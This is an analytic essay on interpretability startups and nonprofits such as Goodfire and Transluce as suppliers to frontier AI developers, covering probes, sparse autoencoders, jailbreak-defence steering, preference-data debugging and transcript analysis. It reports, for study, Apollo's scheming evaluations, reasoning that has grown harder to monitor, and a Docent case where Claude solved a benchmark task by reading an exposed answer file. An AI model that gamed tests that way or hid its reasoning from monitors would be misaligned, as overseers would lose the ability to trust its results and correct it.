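# Interpretability startups and nonprofits as suppliers to frontier AI developers

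## Who the suppliers are and what counts as influence

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) do some of this research themselves. A handful of outside organisations also build interpretability tools and offer developers either the tools or their researchers' labour, some for a fee and others for free. Two of them are Goodfire, a San Francisco company, and Transluce, a nonprofit. In November 2026 both appeared in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the announcement of a pilot in which outside staff work inside the company's systems.

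People disagree about what such arrangements achieve. One view is that outsiders who supply good tools to many developers can improve how those developers build models. Another is that outsiders can do this only while they stay unpaid and publish what they find. A more pessimistic view is that they become contractors who help with whatever the developer wants. Choosing between these views requires knowing what the suppliers provide and deciding what counts as influence.

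### Reading a model from the inside

A language model is a very long calculation. Training sets its parameters, which for a large model are many billions of fixed numbers. When a user types a question, the model converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its parameters and passes the result to the next layer, until the last one produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers computed in between are called activations, and the small units that compute many of them are called neurons. Whoever runs the model can record all of these numbers, but nothing labels what they represent. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand these internal workings in detail.

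The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. To build one for false statements, a researcher feeds the model thousands of sentences labeled true or false and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers h for each sentence. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for the false sentences and negative for the true ones. The probe classifies a new sentence by the sign of that sum.

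A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that researchers did not specify in advance, which a probe cannot. It is a second model that rewrites h as a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from f. Its training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in f, so that a few entries have to account for each input. Researchers look at which texts activate a given entry. If the texts share a recognisable concept, researchers call the entry a feature and name it.

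Researchers used the second model because single neurons seemed too mixed to interpret. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That reasoning is now in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that the field misread its classic examples and can study neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A developer that buys an interpretability tool today may therefore find its underlying method out of favour in a year or two.

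Developers have a practical reason to want such tools anyway. The easiest way to learn why a model did something is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but that reasoning has become less informative, so reading activations is the obvious thing to try next. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

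Activations exist only on the computers that run the model. Someone who uses a closed model through a chat window or a paid interface only sends and receives text, so they have no activations to probe. But anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run it and record every activation. Shone and Dunlap used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for their single-neuron example, although they worked within an Anthropic fellowship.

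In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues wrote in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that research on the internals of reasoning models had gathered around DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, because OpenAI gave outsiders no view of its own models' calculations. As a compromise, they proposed the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Bau directs. The developer keeps the parameters, while the outsider's code runs next to the model and reads its activations. The developer can monitor the traffic and limit how much data leaves. McGrath is chief scientist at Goodfire, and Sarah Schwettmann, another of the four co-authors, holds the same post at Transluce, so both organisations stood to gain from the access the paper urged. Whatever their motives, outsiders need access to a model's internals to study them, and even this compromise requires the developer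 to opt in.

An outsider can develop a method on open models and hope that it carries over to closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum writer testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's recent work on neurons but regretted that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. The writer guessed that some of it does. To find out, a supplier needs permission from the developer, who chooses the model, the length of access and the terms.

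### The organisations

Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Founded in 2024, it sells tools for inspecting and changing models, including Silico, an AI agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments. AI Engineer's *Goodfire*, a company profile from August 2026, lists the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute among its scientific partners and puts its total funding above $200 million. Most of that came from one round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). OpenAI now has Goodfire's researchers and platform at work on its models. Anthropic is one of Goodfire's backers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

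Transluce is a charity under US tax law. Its main product is Docent, a tool for analysing transcripts, the records of what an AI agent was told, wrote and did during a task. It also builds tools that read activations. Donors fund most of this work. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports no 2025 revenue from developers as organisations, but 38% of that year's revenue came from personal donations by employees of Anthropic (32%) and OpenAI (6%). The policy allows paid evaluations if they are disclosed, but Transluce had carried out none by November 2026. According to Schwettmann's biography in the paper by Bau and colleagues, Transluce contracts "with labs and governments" to audit frontier systems. This seems slightly at odds with having done no paid evaluations, but both can be true because a contract can be unpaid.

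Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It looks mostly at what models do and write, so it is an interpretability organisation only in a loose sense, but others may follow its path from nonprofit to company. It operated under a nonprofit sponsor until January 2026, then became a public benefit corporation because, it said, a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Venture investors now fund a product arm, while philanthropy still supports its governance work and part of its research. Apollo Research reports in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025.

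Guide Labs is a borderline case. It raised $9.3 million from venture investors to build language models that are interpretable by design, with outputs traceable to concepts people can understand and to particular training data. That makes it more like a small rival of the frontier developers than a supplier, and it named none of them as a user when it announced the funding.

### Software, expert work and assessments

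An outside supplier can provide software, expert work or an assessment, which differ in who asks the question and who gets the answer. With software, the developer's own staff ask the questions and get the answers, and the supplier may never learn what they found. In expert work, the supplier's researchers work on a problem the developer has and report back to the developer. In an assessment, the outsider forms its own judgement about a model or the developer's safety work. An organisation that does this is an assessor, even if it also sells other services or products. OpenAI describes independent testing in roughly these terms, as open-ended work in which outside teams "apply their own methods" to arrive at a claim.

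Labels are a poor guide to what suppliers do. OpenAI lists Goodfire among its embedded assessors, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the announcement that gives the main objective as monitoring and debugging training runs, and the primary audience as OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, a commentator who welcomed the arrangement, thought it looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". That seems right by the distinction above, because the arrangement is mostly expert work with software attached and includes only a little assessment.

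One organisation can easily end up supplying all three, as Apollo Research already does. It sells Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents, and has done joint research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the organisation's new assessment of OpenAI's models as building on that research. Each kind of work can lead to another. An assessor with more transcripts than its staff can read has to build software, which other people then want. A toolmaker cannot know whether its tool works on frontier models until it has tried the tool on one, which usually means working with the people who trained the model. Product sales can also pay for research that donors would not cover.

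### Four tests of influence

Suppliers like to report that developers use their work, so it helps to decide in advance what such a report would prove. This section ranks four tests of influence by strength and applies them all to one invented example. A supplier called Fenwick has built a probe that detects when a coding agent claims to have run software tests that it never ran. A frontier developer called Halden is about to release a coding agent.

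The weakest test of influence is whether the developer uses the supplier's tool. Halden's engineers install Fenwick's probe and run it on each new checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Fenwick can now name Halden as a user on its website. But the engineers may look at the results only a couple of times, or use the probe only to speed up work they would have done anyway. Public evidence about real suppliers often shows only use. In a funding appeal, Transluce wrote that developers had used its systems "to align frontier models like Claude 4". If accurate, this establishes use but doesn't show what Anthropic, which makes Claude, did differently as a result.

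The next criterion is reach, which means that the findings get to people who make decisions. Suppose the probe flags 4% of the agent's claims to have finished its tests. Fenwick's researchers write this up in two pages, and Halden's head of safety reads them before the meeting that sets the release date. If the note had gone only to the engineer who maintains the probe, Fenwick would have had use without reach. Who counts as a decision-maker depends on the decision. A researcher who chooses what a training run rewards has a good deal of power over the finished model, so Goodfire's reports to OpenAI's researchers may reach decision-makers. Transluce's unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

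A changed decision is a harder test of influence than a careful reading, because a developer can read a finding carefully and still change nothing. Fenwick's finding meets this test if it leads Halden to delay the release by three weeks and retrain the agent without the tasks that had rewarded false reports, and if Halden would otherwise have released on time. If Halden's own testers had raised the same problem a week earlier, Fenwick only confirmed a decision. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the minutes of the meeting stay inside the company. Apollo Research, itself an assessor, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

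The most demanding test is whether the supplier can publish a finding the developer dislikes. This time Halden reads the two pages, disagrees and ships on schedule. Fenwick publishes the 4% figure under its own name. Its contract gives Halden no right to prevent this, but many contracts would. A redaction right lets a developer have material removed from an outsider's report before it appears. Under a broad one, Fenwick might be able to disclose only that it had examined the agent and that Halden had removed a number.

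The tests are ordered by how much control the developer gives up, but passing one does not require passing those before it. An outsider can publish and change nothing, and a developer can change course on advice that the public never hears about. Unlike the other tests, publication still works when the developer does not want to listen, because customers and regulators can act on the finding themselves. Clients hire ordinary contractors to achieve use, reach and a changed decision, so success on those three tests would show that suppliers improve models but could not refute the view that they have become contractors.

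A right to publish does little if a supplier has reasons not to use it. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives an organisation a reason to judge or report something other than what the evidence supports. The tie may be a fee, a shareholding, a former job or the hope of being given access again next year. It can exist without having affected any findings, so pointing one out is not an accusation of dishonesty. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers such ties pervasive among the organisations that evaluate AI, referring mainly to their funding and the movement of staff. Supplying software, expert work and assessments together creates further ties. If Fenwick's probe had helped to train Halden's agent, Fenwick's assessment of the agent would partly be an assessment of its own probe. And if Halden's licence for the probe came up for renewal in the spring,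 Fenwick would have a reason to hold back the 4% figure, and no contract could remove that reason.

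## The case for selling interpretability tools to many developers

Goodfire sells to developers because it believes they would pay for help when a model they trained does something they never intended and they can't find the cause. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, gives the example of the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt "off", but they had no way to identify a specific fault. Ho thinks interpretability tools might have let them trace the problem to a change inside the model and to the training data behind that change.

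When a program crashes, software engineers get an error message identifying the line that failed, and a debugger shows them the value of every variable at that moment. People who train AI models have no equivalent, so they change the data, train again and check whether the fault is gone. A tool that shortened this loop would save them money, which would give them a reason to adopt it even if they cared little about safety. This makes the commercial route attractive to people who do care about safety. Ho's essay lists both sycophancy and scheming among the faults such tools could expose, so a developer that installed them to fix sycophancy would already have them available for scheming, the more serious problem.

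Developers could build the tools themselves, and Anthropic and OpenAI have interpretability teams. When an interviewer raised this in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, Ho replied that a team inside a developer usually studies that developer's own models, while an independent one works on many kinds and can carry lessons between them. Goodfire had by then trained sparse autoencoders on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA, using much the same method as it used on language models, and had matched some of the features to parts of the genome that biologists had already labelled. Expertise is also scarce, which is an argument for a firm that several developers can share. Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time.

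The largest developers have less need to share than the rest. They employ some of those 150 people, who can read the newest models' activations whenever they need to, while Goodfire has to ask for access. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that pretty much every frontier developer uses guardrails based on probes, with OpenAI a possible exception. This is good evidence that developers will use interpretability when it solves a practical problem, but weaker evidence that they will buy it, because a probe is simple enough to build in-house.

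Selling tools could also pay for research on a scale that grants would not. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire said its April 2025 round would fund both research and product development, and promised "a universal, model-agnostic platform" as well as close work with frontier developers. Whether revenue from customers will eventually replace money from investors depends on the products.

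### Ember

Goodfire released its platform, Ember, in December 2024 and described it as the first hosted service of its kind. Customers sent text to Goodfire's servers, which ran one of two open-weight Meta models, Llama 3.3 70B or Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire had already trained sparse autoencoders on these models, so customers could see which features a text activated and turn any of them up or down. Early users included Rakuten, Apollo Research and Haize Labs.

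One of the first applications was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Suppose that a user asks Llama how to build a weapon and wraps the request in an elaborate role-play. As the model processes the prompt, one of its layers produces activations h, and the sparse autoencoder rewrites them as the long, mostly empty list f. To rebuild the activations, the autoencoder adds up the contributions of the active features:

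ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, f₁ is the strength of the first feature, and d₁ is a fixed list of numbers, called the feature's direction, that says what this feature adds to the activations. Let feature 12 respond to role-play that tries to suspend the model's rules, and let feature 40 be active when the model refuses a request. (These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.) On an ordinary prompt f₁₂ is zero and the software does nothing. On this prompt f₁₂ comes out at 6, well above a threshold of 2, so the software adds some multiple α of the refusal direction:

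h′ = h + αd₄₀

The remaining layers continue from h′ instead of h. Because they receive activations like those of a model about to refuse, the model refuses, even though its prompt and parameters are unchanged. Goodfire had described the same kind of intervention on the earlier Llama 3 8B. For Ember, it tested the jailbreak defence on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public dataset, and reported that the defence drastically improved resistance without reducing performance or speed.

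Features can also serve as evidence without changes to the model. Goodfire built a small classifier of sentiment in financial text from three features, which its researchers had named "partial ownership stakes," "gradual improvement," and "business expansion." It was right only 75% of the time, but a person can read the whole classifier and see why it gave each answer.

Choosing α was difficult because small values had no effect and large ones produced gibberish, with a usable range somewhere between. Balsam later offered a geometric explanation. A model may represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and a straight line from Monday to Friday passes through the inside of the circle, where no day is represented. Activations there are unlike anything the model normally produces, so later layers can't process them properly. Goodfire now reports much better control when it moves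 activations along the curve instead of in a straight line.

In the Sequoia interview, Ho called the maps that sparse autoencoders give "partial" and said Goodfire had not yet worked out how to make precise edits to a model without side effects. He also predicted that the field would "figure it all out" in 2028. Ember had meanwhile grown into a general platform for many kinds of model. But Goodfire withdrew its autoencoder demo and programming interface in February 2026, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 talk. The public service had lasted about fourteen months. In the talk, a Goodfire researcher had used Ember to find and steer the feature behind a confidentiality failure in a Llama model.

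### Silico

Goodfire's Silico, launched in 2026, uses an AI agent to investigate models, so customers no longer adjust features by hand. Goodfire built it for its own researchers and decided to sell it after noticing how much faster they worked. A customer asks a question about a model, such as why it fails on a certain kind of input. The agent proposes explanations, designs and runs experiments on the model's activations to distinguish between them, and tries to disprove whichever explanation survives. It can divide a large question among many agents. The customer receives the results and the code that produced them, and can check any step.

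Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, also advertises a "health check" that looks for problems such as undertraining inside a model, and a separate way to spot predictions that rely on accidents of the dataset. Balsam mentions a user whose reinforcement-learning run had collapsed, so that the model began every answer with the same token. The user restored some variety by editing the model's weights. This illustrates the commercial argument for the tool, because it saved the customer the cost of repeating the training run.

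Balsam's best example of a fault inside a model comes from WeirdChat, Transluce's collection of prompts that reliably get strange answers from models. One prompt asks whether someone who has had four drinks should drive everyone home when the others have had eight. Models consistently say yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer, and Balsam reports no other effects. He still calls steering "cheating". It proves that the neuron matters, but a developer wants a model in which the neuron worked properly in the first place. Balsam compares the problem to an old codebase that interpretability researchers have become good at reading but are only beginning to rewrite.

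A Silico subscription costs $1,000 a month and includes enough credit for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Customers who use their own computers aren't charged for computing. Balsam said that Goodfire was not making significant money at this price. A thousand subscribers would bring in $12 million a year, and Goodfire would spend a good part of it on running the agents. A dozen $1 million contracts would bring in as much. Goodfire has had contracts of that size, in which its researchers work alongside the customer's, and Balsam plans to continue them. The subscription fits the idea of one specialist serving many developers, but the income that could support research probably comes from a few large customers.

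Silico's agents currently run only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Goodfire also depends on these two frontier developers as suppliers. The users Balsam names are smaller companies and independent researchers. Prime Intellect, for example, is using Silico to automate the later stages of training.

### Activations from a trillion-parameter model

Frontier developers have reason to ignore a method that works only on small models. Anthropic's best-known early study of sparse autoencoders, published in 2023, used a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Frontier models now have more than a trillion parameters, and an autoencoder for one of them needs activations from billions of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes how its engineers collected these activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight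 model of that size.

The software that runs such models makes their activations hard to record. To keep the processors busy, it splits the model across eight of them, cuts long documents into chunks and mixes chunks from unrelated documents in one batch. A researcher who just saved the activations would get duplicates or fragments, with no record of which words had produced them. Goodfire's engineers modified an open-source program, SGLang, to copy one layer's activations just after the eight processors had merged their results. A separate process moved the copies into the machine's ordinary memory while the model kept running, and another matched the activations to their tokens and wrote the result to disk.

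Each eight-processor machine handled 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines could collect activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, in six hours. A simpler approach would have taken most of a week. The activations came from only one layer but took up about 33 terabytes even after compression. The engineers trained a sparse autoencoder on them and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

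Goodfire gave examples of the steering but did not claim that it made the model better at anything, so the result is mainly one of engineering. It does remove the objection that a model's size alone would keep outsiders from studying it. Ten machines for six hours comes to 480 processor-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train such a model. The main expense is evidently skilled engineers, which supports Ho's argument for a shared specialist. But Anthropic, which would otherwise be an obvious customer, was the only organisation besides Goodfire that Balsam was sure could already do such work at this scale.

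### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The demonstration closest to Ho's original complaint concerns preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of responses. People or other models mark one response in each pair as better, and training makes that response more likely and the other less likely. But the better response may be longer, more flattering and fuller of emojis as well as more accurate, and the model learns all of these traits. Goodfire proposes "intentional design" as an alternative to training a model first and finding out afterwards what it learned.

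Goodfire had earlier studied Olmo 2 7B, one of the models for which the research institute Ai2 publishes the data and recipes as well as the parameters. Goodfire found that before preference training, the model refused prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, but afterward it complied. Goodfire used this naturally occurring case to test ways of finding the responsible data, and thought it more realistic than the usual tests, in which researchers plant bad examples themselves.

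In June 2026 Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, went a step further and tried to predict what a dataset would teach before anyone trained on it. They worked mainly with Dolci, the data behind Ai2's Olmo 3. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account, puts Dolci at about 260,000 pairs. The researchers ran both responses in each pair through the model and a sparse autoencoder, and recorded for each group of related features whether it was more active on the preferred response or the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs into clusters by subject. For each cluster and each group of features they then computed

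Δ = (average difference inside the cluster) − (average difference outside it).

Suppose the features represent refusal and the cluster contains stories about crime. If the preferred responses score 0.30 lower on refusal than the rejected ones inside the cluster, and 0.02 lower outside it, Δ is −0.28. (These figures are also invented.) Training should then make the model less likely to refuse a request written as a crime story. The subtraction matters because preferred responses tend to be longer and so activate more features of all kinds.

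To check the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured which features had changed in its answers. For trends across the dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). When the researchers started from particular kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58. They think this is because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The weaker result is arguably more relevant to safety, since dangerous behaviour often appears only in unusual contexts.

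The clusters revealed things a developer would want to know. Preference training had improved general performance but had also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, and Goodfire traced part of the change to individual preference pairs. In one pair, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a drug dealer. The preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses. When asked, for a thriller, about a character who had illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before this training but tried to comply afterward. A new model trained after the researchers corrected for the harmful examples refused again and kept a similar gain in performance. Goodfire also found a cluster that a developer would be unlikely to test for, fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish.

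The researchers tried several ways of correcting what a dataset teaches. The most obvious is to delete the offending examples or the offending words within them. Another is to change the reward r that training maximises, by subtracting a score s for the unwanted concept with some weight λ:

r′ = r − λs

The model then gains less, or nothing, from expressing the concept. Balsam says that deleting data and adjusting the reward had roughly the same effects and caused similar collateral damage.

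Some faults remained after the corrections. Preference training had taught the models to add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were invented. The corrections made these links less common, but not as rare as they had been before the training. Goodfire expects to need other methods, including one it developed against hallucination. The training had also taught the models to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and the corrections did not fully remove this behavior. Overall sycophancy had barely changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Ho had used sycophancy a year earlier to explain why developers need these tools, and Goodfire could now detect a narrow form of it but not reliably correct it.

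To test the corrections on a known fault, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data so that the preferred responses mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and all of the corrections made these mentions less frequent. But the researchers had prepared a goblin direction in advance from separate examples, so the experiment is better evidence that they can remove a known fault than that they can discover an unknown one.

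Ai2 explained in September 2026 why the study used open data. Goodfire needed the individual preferred and rejected responses, the checkpoints from before and after preference training, the recipe, and a consistent set of tests. Ai2 publishes all of these, but most outsiders can't get any of them from a frontier developer. Leon Bergen, one of the main authors, said that with Olmo "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect.

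### The dispute over single neurons

Ember and the study of Dolci both relied on sparse autoencoders, but in October 2026 Goodfire's Nick Cammarata questioned the need for them in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because they believed that a network runs out of neurons and packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata had helped establish this view with work on InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now attributes this to faults in the model's architecture. When he trained versions with ordinary modern improvements on the same data and at the same size, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

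Cammarata's new explanation is that a neuron's job grows outwards from a starting point, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its triggers were unrelated. He now believes that the famous neuron for cats and cars was also responding to something they share, a V shape.

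For language models, Cammarata offers rough figures from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts the two sides separately. He estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Better tools and different definitions each account for some of the difference. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as a single job. He says he kept a number in the essay partly because early readers felt lost without one.

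Arora, Wu and colleagues had reached part of this conclusion before him. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), they found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of autoencoder features, meaning that it needs a similarly small number of active units. They used the finding to trace how neurons combine to produce an output. Their co-authors include Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce, so two suppliers with different business models had arrived at similar views.

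Goodfire's fuller evidence came in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for any given token. For each input, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of these activations therefore contribute little to prediction, so a researcher can concentrate on the strong ones.

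The same study tested how well short descriptions capture what neurons do. An AI agent experimented on a neuron and described what it appeared to do. A second model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, it used the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, then substituted the guesses to see how much of the damage from switching it off they repaired. In the range where the neuron is strongly active, the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model given the descriptions could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

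These are good results for anyone who wants to interpret a model without first training a second one, but each comes from a test that is easy in one respect. Random text is rarely about a neuron's subject, so telling it apart does not require a very precise description. An average loss can hide serious damage on rare inputs. The forum writer testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used, because the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen. The writer wanted the same tests run on jailbreaks, gibberish, strings known to confuse models, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt.

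Researchers elsewhere objected mainly to Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several responses collected by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also complained that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly.

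Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims further than he had. He said the news was not a full solution, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results, and the November study followed within three weeks. The study partly answers Potts, because it provides measurements where there had been mostly impressions. It does less to answer Hilton, because a label describes roughly when one neuron is active, while an explanation of the model's behaviour would have to describe how very many neurons together produce a decision, so Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be about right.

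Goodfire has a commercial interest in the belief that models are easy to understand, and its critics are right to want its claims in a testable form. But the claims also count against the method on which Goodfire built its first product. They may hurt its business too, because developers have less need of a specialist's autoencoders if anyone with an AI agent and access to a model can read the model's neurons directly. Goodfire can still sell its judgement about which experiments to run. Balsam says Silico's users notice this judgement most, and that Goodfire's researchers wrote all of the agent's skills and prompts by hand.

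### What carries over to closed models

Every result described here comes from a model whose parameters are public. Ember ran on Llama, the trillion-parameter work used Kimi, the preference study used Llama and Olmo, and the neuron studies used two versions of Qwen. Goodfire's current work at OpenAI could add results from a frontier developer's closed model.

Balsam argues that the difference matters less than it used to. He says that open models have nearly caught up, that Goodfire has also predicted the effects of training on models as large as Kimi K3 and GLM, and that it has extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. His interviewer had pointed out that no open model has gone through as much reinforcement learning as the frontier models. Architecture and training are therefore probably bigger uncertainties than size. Closed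 models may have unfamiliar architectures, and their heavier reinforcement learning may produce internal patterns that nobody has yet seen in an open model.

The methods also require different things from a developer. A supplier needs to run the model and record its activations to study neurons. Finding the examples that led a model to write about illegal guns also requires the training data, which developers guard closely. Silico can run on the customer's own machines, so a developer could use it to examine its data without handing the data to Goodfire's researchers.

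## The case for a nonprofit that keeps its tools public

A developer that examines its models with bought software on its own machines can keep the results to itself, and it alone decides whether the software was good enough. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann launched Transluce in October 2024 to change this. They wrote in its founding letter that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters" of their systems' safety, because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They wanted the public to help decide whether a model is safe to release, which is hard when nobody outside the company has seen how the model was assessed.

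Transluce planned to build tools, release the code and apply them first to open-weight models, so that anyone could repeat the analysis and point out mistakes. It would then take the tools to developers and governments, so that internal assessments "reach the same standards as public best practices". The open-weight stage is important to this argument because if Transluce and a developer disagree about a model such as Llama, an outsider can download it and check who is right, which isn't possible with a closed model.

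The founders also wanted AI to do most of the analysis, since a model produces far more activations and text than people can read. They released three tools with the letter. One described what makes each neuron active, and another displayed those neurons and let a user turn them up or down. The third was an agent that searched for prompts to bring out a chosen behaviour, using only the model's text output. Most of Transluce's best-known work since then has been of this third kind.

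### Docent

A single AI agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. A benchmark usually reduces such transcripts to a percentage of tasks solved. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presented software that helps people find out what agent behavior produced that percentage. Docent reads only transcripts, not activations.

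A user usually starts with Docent's summaries, which mark where an agent made mistakes or progress. The user can then ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether the agent did anything irrelevant to its task. A language model searches every transcript for instances, and Docent groups the answers. Docent also saves copies of the agent's virtual machine as the agent works, so the user can return to an earlier step, change something and let the agent continue.

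Meng and colleagues tried this on InterCode, a set of security exercises in which an agent has to recover a hidden string of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 79 exercises five times each and succeeded in 68.6% of the 395 attempts. The researchers asked Docent to group the reasons the agent got stuck, noticed that it kept calling programs that weren't installed, and asked which ones. The missing software included a program for reading hidden data in image files, another for inspecting network traffic and a Python library for cryptography. After the researchers installed these and others and switched on internet access, the same model succeeded in 78% of attempts, or about 37 more than before.

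In its short description of the result, Transluce credits only the added packages, but internet access must have helped too, because at least one exercise required the agent to download a file. Either way, the original score partly reflected the test environment.

The agent still failed eleven exercises every time. The researchers went through them by hand and found that four were broken. For example, the answer key for one named the owner of an internet address, but the owner had since changed. The agent solved five of the other seven after a small intervention, such as a reminder to open a file named "hidden", but failed the last two despite all the help the researchers gave.

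Broken tests can also make a model look more capable or more careful than it is. In Cybench, a harder set of security exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved one task by reading the answer in an exposed configuration file. When the researchers removed the answer, it failed all ten attempts. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will help with harmful requests, Claude refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message showed it a file path containing the words "harmful_tools". Without those words in the path, it no longer refused.

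These examples make a persuasive case that someone should read the transcripts, but they are weaker evidence that Docent reads them accurately. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that its summaries often contained false positives, and they were still planning to study the accuracy of its findings. In June 2026, the Docent team followed up with Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), which presents a framework meant to make such analyses verifiable.

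### Investigator agents and the propensity bound

Docent can only find behaviour that somebody has already recorded. To discover what a model might do, Transluce trains investigator agents, which are language models that write prompts for another model. The prompts are meant to resemble what a real user might type, so that the results are relevant to ordinary use.

Training starts with a rubric, a set of questions used to judge whether a reply shows the behaviour. The investigator writes a prompt, the subject replies, and a judge model applies the rubric. The investigator receives a reward when the behaviour appears, and over many rounds it learns which situations produce it.

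This works badly for rare behaviour. Suppose one prompt brings out a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts and another never does. An investigator that samples a hundred replies to each will almost certainly get no dangerous replies, so it can't learn that the first prompt was better. Schwettmann's *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes how Transluce solves this by sampling replies from a separate proposal model and using them to calculate a lower bound on the subject's behaviour. Transluce calls this the propensity bound, or PRBO.

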